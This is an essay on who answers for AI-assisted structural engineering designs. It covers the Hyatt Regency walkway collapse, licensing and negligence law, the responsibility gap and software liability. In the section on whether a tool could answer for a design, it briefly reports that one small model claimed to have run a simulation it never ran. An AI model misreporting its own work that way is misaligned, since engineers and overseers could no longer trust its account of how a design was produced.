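On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The court counted 114 dead and at least 186 injured. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the failure to the joints between the fourth-floor walkway and the steel rods that held it up.

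The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original drawings, six long rods came down from the roof. Each passed through a cross-beam of the upper walkway and continued to a cross-beam of the lower one, with a nut and washer under each beam to support it. Under the design loads, each walkway pressed on each of its nuts with a force P of about 90 kilonewtons. The lower walkway's load went up the rod without resting on the upper beam, so the nut under that beam carried only P, although the top of the rod carried 2P.

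The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had difficulty making this and proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the upper beam, and the other ran from the upper beam, about 10 centimetres further in, to the lower walkway, which now hung from the upper walkway instead of from the roof. The top rod still carried 2P, so someone who checked only the loads on the rods would have seen no difference. But the nut under the upper beam now had to hold up both walkways, so its load doubled from P to 2P. Similarly, two people hanging from one rope each have to grip only hard enough to hold their own weight. If the lower one grabs the other's ankles instead, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's hands have to hold two people.

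A joint that met the city's building code should have survived at least 1.67 times its design load. The investigators tested replicas and pieces of the wreckage to see how far the real joints fell short:

| Upper walkway joint | One rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Strength estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
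| Estimated strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

When the walkways fell, the most heavily loaded joint carried at most about 95 kilonewtons, 84 of which came from the walkways' own weight. The original joint design was also well below code, though the investigators concluded that it would have held that evening's crowd.

Several people had a chance to stop this. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural firm G.C.E., meant the fabricator, Havens, to design the joints, but his drawings did not say so. Havens assumed the joints were already designed, so neither firm designed them. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about the change from one rod to two, Duncan replied that it was basically the same. He also assured an architect that the change was sound, without having done the necessary calculations. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all put their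 review stamps on the fabricator's drawings. After part of the atrium roof fell during construction for an unrelated reason, the owner paid G.C.E. extra to recheck the whole atrium. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

No AI was involved, but the same thing could easily happen with a drafting tool. If the tool fills in a connection that the engineer never calculated, the drawing looks just as complete as if someone had calculated it, and everyone who relies on the drawing later may assume that someone did.

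### What the court held

Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint against Duncan, the firm, and its president, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. After 27 days of hearings before a state commission, the board revoked all three licences. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). It struck out only one finding against Gillum, because the board had not charged him with it.

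Gillum had sealed the drawing that showed the joint without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. The court agreed that this was gross negligence, which the commission had defined as conduct showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The commission could infer the indifference from what Gillum did and failed to do, without proof of what he was thinking.

Gillum also had to answer for work he had not seen when he used his seal. Under the statute of the time, an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, so he was responsible for Duncan's mistakes and the fabricator's later drawings. Missouri still allows such disclaimers under *Section 327.411* of its statutes.

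Gillum had two defences that an engineer using AI might also try. He argued that engineers customarily leave such connections to fabricators, but the court replied that a custom cannot override a statute. He also testified that he had no authority over the fabricator's employees and so could not accept responsibility for what they drew. The court rejected this too, because he could not delegate the duty. It found it inconceivable that the legislature, which had exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, meant to excuse engineers for decisions made by people whom the board could not discipline. A licensing board has even less power over software, so by the same reasoning an engineer who uses a connection designed by an AI tool remains responsible for it.

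The ruling also allows engineers to be disciplined for errors that cause no damage. The engineers objected that one of their errors, specifying ordinary instead of high-strength steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse, since the rods held. The court found this irrelevant. A claim for compensation requires a link between the error and the damage, but the engineers could be disciplined once the hotel was built to their defective design with their approval, whether or not anything later fell. A board could therefore discipline an engineer for sealing an unchecked AI design for a footbridge, even if the footbridge is still standing.

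In his second defence, Gillum used the premise about control to argue that he should not be held responsible, because he had no control. The court held that he was responsible because he had sealed the documents, and that it was up to him to get the control he needed or to disclaim the documents in writing. He could have done either. His firm had a contractual duty to review the fabricator's drawings, and it approved them. The case therefore does not settle how a court should treat an engineer who checked properly and could not have found the error.

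### Whether somebody must always answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons for wanting someone to blame when a person's wrong conduct causes harm. If designers and operators can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who have been wronged also lose a legitimate target for their anger and may look for a scapegoat. For bridges, the incentive to take care is probably the most important reason, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue for it from philosophy and law and do not measure it.

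But societies do not always hold someone responsible for an accident. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. A town could treat a collapsed footbridge the same way and compensate the victims from a public fund.

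This would be a poor arrangement for most structural failures, because engineers usually know how to prevent them. The Hyatt joints needed ordinary calculations, and Duncan testified that he had made one of them, although the firm had no record of it. The case for holding someone accountable is much weaker when ordinary care would not have prevented the failure. Licensing already allows for this to some extent, since an engineer's seal does not guarantee that a structure will stand.

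### Whether a tool could answer

Whoever answers for a design must be able to explain it and have something to lose. Language models can explain a design at any length, but their explanations don't necessarily describe how it was produced. For example, Jeon and colleagues' small model reported a simulation that it never ran. Better models may describe how they produced a design more faithfully, so this part of the argument could weaken.

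The argument about sanctions seems stronger. An engineer has an income and a reputation to protect, and so has a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. A town can stop using a bad tool, and its developer can retrain it. Both may prevent the next error, perhaps more reliably than suspending an engineer would. But the losses fall on the people who sell or use the tool, so sanctions can encourage care only by influencing those people.

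This doesn't rule out, in principle, holding something other than a human being responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recall an old complaint that corporations have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", yet Missouri revoked G.C.E.'s certificate along with the two men's. That worked because people behind the firm felt the loss. Missouri also lets a corporation practise engineering only if its directors have put a named, registered engineer in charge of the work. Some lawyers have suggested a comparable legal status for AI systems, "electronic personhood". A system with that status and its own funds could pay for a collapse, but with current tools, people would still need to answer for it. ASCE's sentence is best read as a claim about today's tools and sanctions, and on that reading it is correct.

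### The responsibility gap

Matthias gives the fullest argument that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide, and having alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. But a machine that learns behaves in ways that nobody wrote down and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is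 unrealistic, or face the gap.

Much of this fits generative design tools, since no one can predict from a manual which girder a language model will propose. But Matthias's machines act on the world directly, such as a lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and a robot pet that knocks over a child. A proposed girder has no physical effect until an engineer adopts it and a contractor builds it, which normally takes months.

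In a footnote to his example of an automated cancer test, Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He dismisses this because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert in control, nobody would need the machines.

Engineers have adopted the remedy that he dismisses, and for bridges it is more plausible than he allows. Checking a design can take far less work than finding it, as with the optimised 30-member truss, so the machine is useful there even with an expert in control. His remark applies better to a large drawing set, where a careful reading might take nearly as long as the drafting would have. The firm then saves money only if the engineer reads less carefully, and the person who seals the set gradually loses the control that made it fair to hold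 them responsible.

### What counts as control

Structural engineers who write about the ethics of AI often recommend keeping a human in the loop. Plevris and Hosamo (2025) include this in their framework in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, alongside validation and explainability. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop is not enough for control, because the person may lack the information to judge what the system is doing, or may have no real option except to press a button when a light comes on. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to apply more widely, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control.

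One condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the facts that matter and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to keep doing so when those facts or reasons change. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly failed this condition. Its high score on familiar pictures hid the fact that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

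An engineer can run a similar test on a footbridge tool. The foundations should get bigger if the soil report gets worse, and the deck should be higher if the flood level rises. A tool that returns the same foundation for both soils is not tracking the soil, even if the drawing looks sensible. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator already asks engineers to check how outputs shift when inputs change, which nearly puts this condition into practice.

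The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who was in a position to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot checked properly and the system still failed because of a hidden flaw, responsibility can pass to its designers or maintainers.

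This account supports engineers' main claim that responsibility has to end with people, but it gives less support to the rule that the engineer of record must approve everything. The relevant people could include programmers, inspectors or those who write building codes, and a system can be under meaningful control even if someone other than its immediate user controls it. The engineer's special place must come from something else, most likely from being the only person who knows both the design and the site and can still refuse to let the bridge go ahead.

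### When the reviewer takes the blame

Insisting on a responsible person can also be unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the problem with a clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not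 to shut down the reactor. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that the people who designed the control room and ran the plant had shaped those mistakes and got less of the blame.

Gillum ran the firm, had the authority to check the joint, and told the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. A more worrying case would be a salaried engineer whose employer buys a drafting tool, triples the number of projects and allows an afternoon to review each drawing set. This engineer is formally allowed to reject anything, but rejecting much of it would mean missing every deadline. If a bridge then fails, the board will identify the engineer from the seal on the drawings long before it finds out who set the schedule.

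Engineers have some protection that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked, because they work over weeks instead of minutes and nothing gets built until they sign. Whether that amounts to control depends on whether their employer gives them the time, the information and the freedom to refuse. The court in the Hyatt case reasoned that the engineer had to take control because he was responsible. Elish's argument implies that firms, in turn, should not assign responsibility to someone they have not put in a position to exercise it.

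### Letting the firm or the software maker answer

If the individual engineer can become a crumple zone, one remedy is to hold larger organisations accountable. Matthias has moved towards this view, saying in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Many places already hold engineering firms accountable, including China, where the design firm adds its seal, and Missouri, where G.C.E. lost its certificate. A firm decides how much time reviewers get and which tools they use, so holding it accountable fits the premise about control well. But in a large organisation, each person may have contributed or known too little to deserve blame for the result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Missouri's statute avoids this by making "a known and identified certificated engineer", in the court's words,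 responsible and holding the firm accountable too. Holding both accountable seems better than holding only one. If only the firm is accountable, everyone inside it can assume that a colleague checked the joint, which is roughly what went wrong between G.C.E. and Havens, and if only the engineer is, the firm has little reason to leave enough time for checking.

The software maker is a weaker candidate to answer for the whole bridge. It may know a great deal about the model, but it has not seen the soil tests and doesn't know that the town plans to drive a maintenance truck across the deck. It could reasonably answer for what it controls, such as how it tested the tool and whether it disclosed known weaknesses. Matthias's rule about manuals suggests a similar division, in which the maker answers when a tool departs from its specification and the engineer answers for how it was used. But the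 rule only works if there is a specification, and a general-purpose chatbot has none for girder sizes. To share responsibility, a maker would have to commit to something an engineer could hold it to, for example that a tool correctly designs a defined set of bolted connections.

The maker's product liability is a separate question from the engineer's responsibility. The maker might owe compensation for a defect, but the engineer still has to explain to the board why the defect got through.

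### Answering without approving every output

The three premises also do not imply that a person must approve each thing the tool produces. Engineers are responsible for far more than they personally approve. A finite element model of a modest building contains thousands of numbers that no one reads, and Gillum had to answer for drawings made after he used his seal. Under the tracing condition, too, a person can exercise control through earlier decisions, such as choosing a tool, testing it and setting limits on what it may do.

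An engineer might let a tool detail 400 connections, have conventional software check them all, and examine only some by hand. The Hyatt case helps in choosing which ones. The court described three kinds of connection. Simple ones carry no unusual loads, and a fabricator's staff without engineering training can take them from a standard manual. Complex ones carry extreme loads or loads from several directions and need an engineer. Special ones start out simple but have some feature that the manual does not fully cover. The walkway joints were special. They were also non-redundant, so if one failed, the others could not carry its load and the whole walkway would fall. G.C.E.'s own procedures required a detailed check of every special connection, but nobody did one on the joint that failed.

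The judges added that the care an engineer owes rises in direct proportion to the potential for harm. This principle is more useful than requiring approval of every output. An engineer could delegate most of a footbridge's handrail details to a tool and check them lightly, but would have to give personal attention to any joint whose failure would make the deck fall. The principle depends on someone recognising that joint among 400 that look alike, and Duncan missed the critical detail even though a technician had pointed to it.

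Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, gives a medical example of using a tool without deferring to it. IBM sold an AI system called Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and trained it largely on hypothetical patients and the advice of a few doctors at one American hospital. In tests it gave unsafe recommendations, including a drug linked to severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding severely. Hoke finds no reports that it harmed real patients and credits the doctors' own judgement, though the absence of reports is fairly weak evidence. By Hoke's account, the system was mainly useful for confirming diagnoses or treatment plans that doctors had already made, so they could compare its output with their own work. An engineer who receives a finished AI drawing set may have no work of their own to compare it with.

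### Licensing the people who build the tools

Another response is to leave the engineer's duty as it is and extend similar duties to AI developers. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same licensure standards as professional engineers. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, goes further and proposes licensing anyone who builds commercial AI products. AI engineers would train to a common standard, prove their competence, follow technical and ethical rules written largely by their own profession, and risk losing their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care.

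Sharma's reasoning is close to the engineers'. Buyers and regulators cannot see inside a model, companies have commercial reasons to release it early, and its developers are best placed to stop a bad product. She points to the hundreds of AI tools developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them and judged none ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. A licensed developer would have had a professional duty to refuse, and reason to fear the consequences of failing to do so.

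Licensing developers would place responsibility on people who have some of the control that engineers lack. A bridge engineer cannot find out what data a model learned from or which tests its developer skipped. But licensing would not close Matthias's gap. Sharma writes that once an AI system is built, even its developers cannot say exactly how it makes decisions. A licensed developer could therefore answer for the training data, the tests and the warnings, but hardly for a particular girder. Licensing also faces the problem of many hands, because large teams build these models and it is not obvious whose seal would go on one or what that person would have had to supervise.

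NSPE's wording also leaves it unclear whether its proposal would cover drafting tools. A developer could argue that a program has only an indirect impact on public safety if all its drawings go to a licensed engineer. That argument gets stronger the more firmly the profession insists that engineers review everything. The Hyatt case is a precedent for it, because Missouri's licensing law exempted the fabricator's employees and left the engineers responsible for those employees' drawings.

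## Who pays when an AI-assisted design fails

A licensing board can end an engineer's career, but it does not compensate those harmed by a failed design. If a town's footbridge sags because an AI tool specified too light a girder, the town would normally seek repair costs from the engineer of record and the engineering firm, as would a pedestrian seeking compensation for an injury. In the United States, both would usually have to prove negligence. The firm may then try to recover some of the money from the company that sold the tool, but under current law it is unlikely to recover much.

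### How a negligence claim works

The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC, 2014) describes negligence as failing to take the required degree of care towards someone to whom you owe a duty. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the usual requirements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Lawyers often split resulting harm into causation and loss.

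An engineer clearly owes a duty to the client and to people who will foreseeably use the structure. The duty can also extend to contractors. ConstructionRisk's *Contractor suit against engineer for negligent design dismissed* (2019) describes a case in which the court accepted that an engineering firm could owe a duty to a contractor bound to follow its specifications.

Breach is harder to prove. The claimant has to show that the engineer fell below the standard of care, the skill and care that a reasonable member of the profession would have used in the same circumstances. In *City of Eveleth v. Ruble* (1974), Minnesota's supreme court held that this ordinarily requires expert testimony on both the standard and the consequences of departing from it. The contractor in ConstructionRisk's case failed to prove breach. It showed that the project documents contained errors, but its own expert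 conceded that "no set of documents are perfect", and the court dismissed the suit.

An engineer who seals a drawing containing a wrong dimension from an AI tool is not automatically negligent. To prove negligence, the town's expert would have to explain which checks a competent engineer would have made on that drawing and which of them this engineer left out.

For the engineer to be liable, the breach must also have caused the harm. If the engineer never checked the girder but the bridge failed because the contractor used weak bolts, the engineer was careless but owes nothing for the collapse. The same is true if a proper check would have missed the error. Licensing boards can discipline an engineer without showing that the breach caused the harm, as the Hyatt case showed.

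Finally, the claimant must have a loss that the law compensates, and the court must divide it among those at fault. In a Washington State case about a condominium building that had not collapsed, a jury found both the structural engineering firm and the contractor negligent because defects had made the building dangerous in a large earthquake. According to Cressman (2016), the jury put the damages at $1,149,332 and the engineering firm's share of the fault at 97.5%, but the court entered judgment against the firm for the whole sum. It did so under joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect everything from any one of the wrongdoers.

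### Reasonable care instead of a perfect result

In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), the Minnesota Supreme Court explained why engineers and architects are not liable for every unsatisfactory design. The city had hired architect Kenneth Walijarvi to design an addition to its city hall. When the city became worried about damp in the basement during construction, Walijarvi wrote back that, in his firm's opinion, it would stay watertight. Water later seeped in, and the repairs were expensive.

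The city argued that anyone who agrees to design a building implicitly promises that it will be fit for its purpose. Under that rule, the city would only have had to show that the basement leaked. The court rejected the rule because architects, engineers, doctors and lawyers work in what it called "somewhat inexact sciences" and have to allow for natural factors that nobody can measure completely. Designers must therefore use the skill and judgement of similar professionals, and the client bears the risk of difficulties that such skill could not foresee. The city could still try to prove at trial that the design was negligent.

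The judges also explained why the law is harsher on manufacturers than on architects. A manufacturer can test a product thoroughly before selling it, whereas an architect normally has one chance to get a building right. And a client who has worked with an architect for months knows whom to sue, unlike a shopper who bought a product through a long chain of distributors.

This reasoning also holds when AI does much of the design. The court wrote that it could accept liability without fault if structural design were only the "mechanical application of immutable physical principles", and software that sizes ordinary beams comes close to that. But the court rejected the city's argument for such liability in routine tasks. It reasoned that ordinary negligence law deals easily with mistakes in simple work, and that a special rule for simple tasks would force every trial to begin with a dispute over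 whether the task was simple. Both reasons apply equally to AI. A model that draws the bridge also has no more information than the engineer about the soil between two boreholes.

Engineers will therefore probably still be held to the standard of reasonable care. The comparison with manufacturers fits the tool's developer much better, because a developer can test its software on thousands of trial bridge designs before selling it.

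The standard of reasonable care with AI is only starting to become clear. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI before issuing the final version in July 2026. The law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises the draft. Under it, a professional who uses an AI system without first looking into its suitability is likely to be in breach of duty, and in many cases so is one who does not disclose the use of AI. The draft is stricter on disclosure than NSPE's ethics board was in Case 24-2.

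### When the software was wrong

Engineers have relied on faulty programs for decades, and the best-documented dispute resembles what might happen with an AI tool. *Professional Practices*, a column in Consulting-Specifying Engineer from about 2002, describes a structural engineer who used a program from a prominent materials association to set the thickness of the floors in a five-storey medical office building. The floors were too thin and drooped at the corners. The association had known about the bug, which appeared only in limited circumstances, and was already preparing a revision. The defence was that a reasonable engineer may use a widely distributed program and cannot be expected to find a hidden error in it. The parties settled, so no court ruled on this argument.

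The columnist considered blaming the program a credible defence but knew of no ruling in which it had saved an architect or engineer from a finding of negligence. The columnist also warned that the defence may fail if the error leads to a building code violation, because some states presume negligence in that case. This was one person writing more than twenty years ago, who may have known of no successful defences partly because insurers settle the stronger cases. Still, *Responsible Use of Computer Technology by Engineers* (Laurie and Becker, 2004) likewise describes engineers as "prime targets" when people try to recover losses from computer-related failures.

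Who pays depends largely on whether the program was faulty or the engineer misused a sound one. HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering* cites an ASCE committee that attributed 58% of computer errors to users, 25% to software, and most of the rest to hardware. An engineer who enters the wrong data or picks an unsuitable program is in the same position as one who makes a mistake by hand. The article's main example is the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, whose roof collapsed in January 1978 after days of bad weather. The engineers had trusted an oversimplified computer model and ignored sagging during construction. The article states that they bore full responsibility, though it cites no court judgment.

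Generative tools make this distinction harder to draw. If an engineer types a request for a 20-metre span with a crowd load and the model leaves out the crowd, the engineer might have worded the request badly, or the model might have failed at a task it should handle. Which of these happened may not matter much for the engineer's own liability. The slab engineer could argue that nobody in the profession knew of the bug, but language models are widely known to make unpredictable mistakes, so an engineer who skips the check cannot claim to be surprised by one. The slab engineer's defence should work better for someone who relied on a conventional solver with a long record, even if an AI agent operated it.

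As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI-assisted engineering design, and no claim over one seems to have become public. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, describes AI liability as an area in which few cases have reached the courts. The Taskforce's statement itself, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, finds existing English law flexible enough to cope. It treats AI as a tool with no legal personality, so liability stays with the user.

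The nearest precedents come from other fields. In *Clinco v. Commissioner*, a lawyer cited four cases to the United States Tax Court, which found that AI had apparently made up three of them. Webber and Newkirk (2026), both accountants, discuss the case in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* and conclude that the professional or business that relied on the output is responsible for AI errors, not the developer. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

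Based on these cases, a court would very likely consider the engineer's liability first. The cases give less guidance on how much checking the court would expect. Anyone with a legal database can find an invented citation in minutes, but a girder that is 15% too weak looks normal, and finding the error requires redoing the calculation.

### Whether refusing AI could become negligent

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* left Norfolk, Virginia, towing coal barges to New York. Two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but neither tug had a working radio receiver because the captains' own sets were broken and the tugs' owner had supplied none. Only one towing line routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

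In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugs' owner could say that it had done what nearly everyone in the business did. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that courts ultimately decide what care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The tugs were liable because working radios would have brought them storm warnings.

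The argument about the radio could easily apply to an AI checker. Suppose the footbridge drawings show one grade of bolt and the specification another, nobody notices, and the weaker bolts break. If a cheap program would have found the conflict and some firms already use one, the town's lawyer will ask why this firm did not. *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), written by an engineer and a lawyer for the engineering firm SGH, raises the same possibility. It borrows its reasoning from debates about self-driving cars, where the argument is that a technology can become obligatory once it is demonstrably better than most people, even if it is imperfect.

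But Hand was judging tug owners, and courts treat professionals differently. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* explains that American courts compare architects and engineers with their peers, not with the best available technology. English law has a similar rule, the Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 medical case and protects professionals who follow a practice accepted by others in their field. HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* points out that the standard can change when the practice does. The UKJT's statement takes the same view. Its test, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used AI in that context, judged by professional guidance and evidence of what competent colleagues do.

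For engineers, leaving out an AI check would probably become negligent only after many competent firms had adopted it. Under Hand's reasoning alone, it could become negligent sooner.

The facts of the tug case also set a fairly high standard for claimants. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard such a forecast. A claimant would have to show that an AI checker was similarly cheap and reliable, and that the engineer would have acted on its warning. The models that Mankodiya and colleagues used to review submittals raised many false alarms, so an engineer could plausibly testify that they would have missed the one true warning. The argument should succeed first for narrow checks like the one on bolt grades, where a person can confirm each warning in seconds.

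Moving early also carries legal risk. The law firm WSHB's *Innovation and exposure* reports that designers increasingly face claims for specifying something new, such as 3D-printed construction or mass timber. An engineer who replaced an established check with an untested AI tool could face a similar claim. Adding the AI check to the existing one avoids both risks but takes some extra work.

### What the American software maker owes

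An engineering firm that has paid for a failure will naturally want to recover the money from the tool's maker. The main obstacle is the licence the firm accepted when it installed the software. SGH expects technology firms to have "rock-solid" terms that disclaim all liability for output and make the user responsible for verifying it.

Courts have enforced terms of this kind against construction companies. In 1993, the contractor Mortenson used a program by Timberline Software to prepare a bid for a medical centre in Seattle. The program displayed the same error message 19 times on the day of the bid. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found its bid was about $1.95 million too low. An internal Timberline memo showed that the company had known of a bug for months and had sent a newer version to some customers. But the licence limited Timberline's liability to the licence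 fee, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld that limit in *M.A. Mortenson Company, Inc. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson denied having seen the terms, but the court held that it had accepted them by using the software.

The town is in an even weaker position because it never bought the software. An oil company called Hou-Tex was in the same position when its geological contractor used a program called SeisVision to choose where to drill. Because of a bug, the well was drilled about 400 metres from the right spot, and it was dry. The program's maker, Landmark Graphics, had known about the bug for months before drilling began but had sent a corrected version to only some of its clients. Hou-Tex still recovered nothing in *Hou-Tex, Inc. v. Landmark Graphics* (Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals, 2000).

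The court rejected Hou-Tex's negligence claim under the economic loss rule, which generally requires a person who has lost only money, without physical injury or property damage, to rely on a contract instead of suing for negligence. It reasoned that Hou-Tex had settled its risks in its contract with the geological contractor and Landmark had settled its own in its licences, so letting Hou-Tex sue Landmark directly would upset both agreements. The claim for breach of an express warranty also failed because of Landmark's "as is" terms.

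The economic loss rule can bar a negligence claim even when there is physical damage. A steam turbine at a Texas power plant was damaged after Emerson upgraded its control system. Emerson had no part in making or installing the turbine, but the Fifth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, still applied the rule and denied recovery in negligence. In what appears to be the same dispute, Claims Journal's *Economic Loss Rule Bars Insurer Recovery for Utility's Damaged Turbine* gives the amount at stake as nearly $8 million.

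The same rule can protect engineers, though less reliably. Anderson explains in *Structural engineer's liability to homeowners' association for structurally unsafe building* that Washington allows negligence claims based on a risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The condominium owners recovered their $1.1 million through such a claim.

An injured pedestrian has a better chance of winning a claim against the software maker, because the economic loss rule does not apply to bodily harm and the pedestrian never accepted the licence. American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether software counts as a product. The Texas judges treated SeisVision as one for that appeal only, and said they did not mean that all programs are products. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to blame* discusses the same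 uncertainty for AI, which courts could instead treat as a service. They might then ask whether the provider exercised a professional level of care.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that caused addiction and harmed mental health, and awarded $6 million. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) uses that verdict to interpret the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI. The verdict is less helpful for deciding who is liable when an AI-assisted bridge design fails. People who use a social network encounter its features directly, whereas a licensed engineer decides whether a proposed girder gets built. If the bridge collapsed, the toolmaker would argue that the engineer's decision caused the collapse, not the software.

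Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, rejecting the argument that users can check for themselves. That argument is considerably stronger for the maker of a design tool, because its users are licensed to check designs and charge for doing so, while Google's users are members of the public with a quick question.

English law currently gives claimants little recourse against the developer of an AI tool. The UKJT concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. According to CMS's account of the draft, strict product liability applies to AI only when it is part of a tangible product, which would exclude a program that produces drawings. The UKJT's statement does not bind any court, but the law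 firm Mills & Reeve expects judges to pay attention to it.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it.

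Under the directive, software is a product whether it is installed on a computer or accessed through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

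Under one provision, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a clause like the one that protected Timberline would have no effect. Under another, that liability stays the same even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, so the maker of a design tool could not reduce what it owes an injured pedestrian by arguing that the engineer should have caught the error.

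Only natural persons can claim under the directive, which excludes the town and the engineering firm. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes or to data used for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss either. If the footbridge falls, a cyclist can claim for a broken leg and a damaged bicycle, but a courier who uses a bicycle only for work can claim just for the leg. The town cannot use the directive to recover the cost of a new bridge, and the firm cannot use it to recover what it has paid the town. National law may give them other claims, and the vendor's terms may matter again there.

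The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If an engineer runs a model supplied this way on the firm's own computer, perhaps to keep the client's data confidential, an injured person may have no manufacturer to claim against.

Courts will also have to decide what counts as the defective product when an AI tool produces a faulty bridge design. Under the recitals to the EU's Product Liability Directive, "information", such as media files and e-books, is not a product. A toolmaker might argue that a drawing is information too. The better reply is that the claim concerns the program that generated the drawing, and the program is clearly a product, but no court has tested this argument.

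The directive treats a digital manufacturing file, such as one that tells a machine how to produce an item, as a product in its own right. A steel girder is movable before it is installed, so an engineering firm that sold a fabricator an AI-generated file to drive its cutting and drilling machines might itself count as a manufacturer and be liable without fault. That would be much stricter than the reasonable care that *Mounds View* requires, and firms that deliver such files in Europe should probably get legal advice.

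### Insurance and AI exclusions

Engineering firms normally cover negligence claims with professional liability insurance, also called errors-and-omissions insurance or, in Britain, professional indemnity insurance. The policy pays for legal defence and damages up to a limit, after the firm has paid a deductible. In the United States, defence costs often count towards the limit, so a long dispute leaves less money for repairs.

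These policies usually cover claims made while they are in force, even if the engineer did the work years earlier, as long as it was not before an agreed date. If the firm designs the footbridge in 2026 and the town claims in 2033, the claim falls under the 2033 policy. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2030, the firm could therefore lose cover for a design that was insured when it sealed the drawings.

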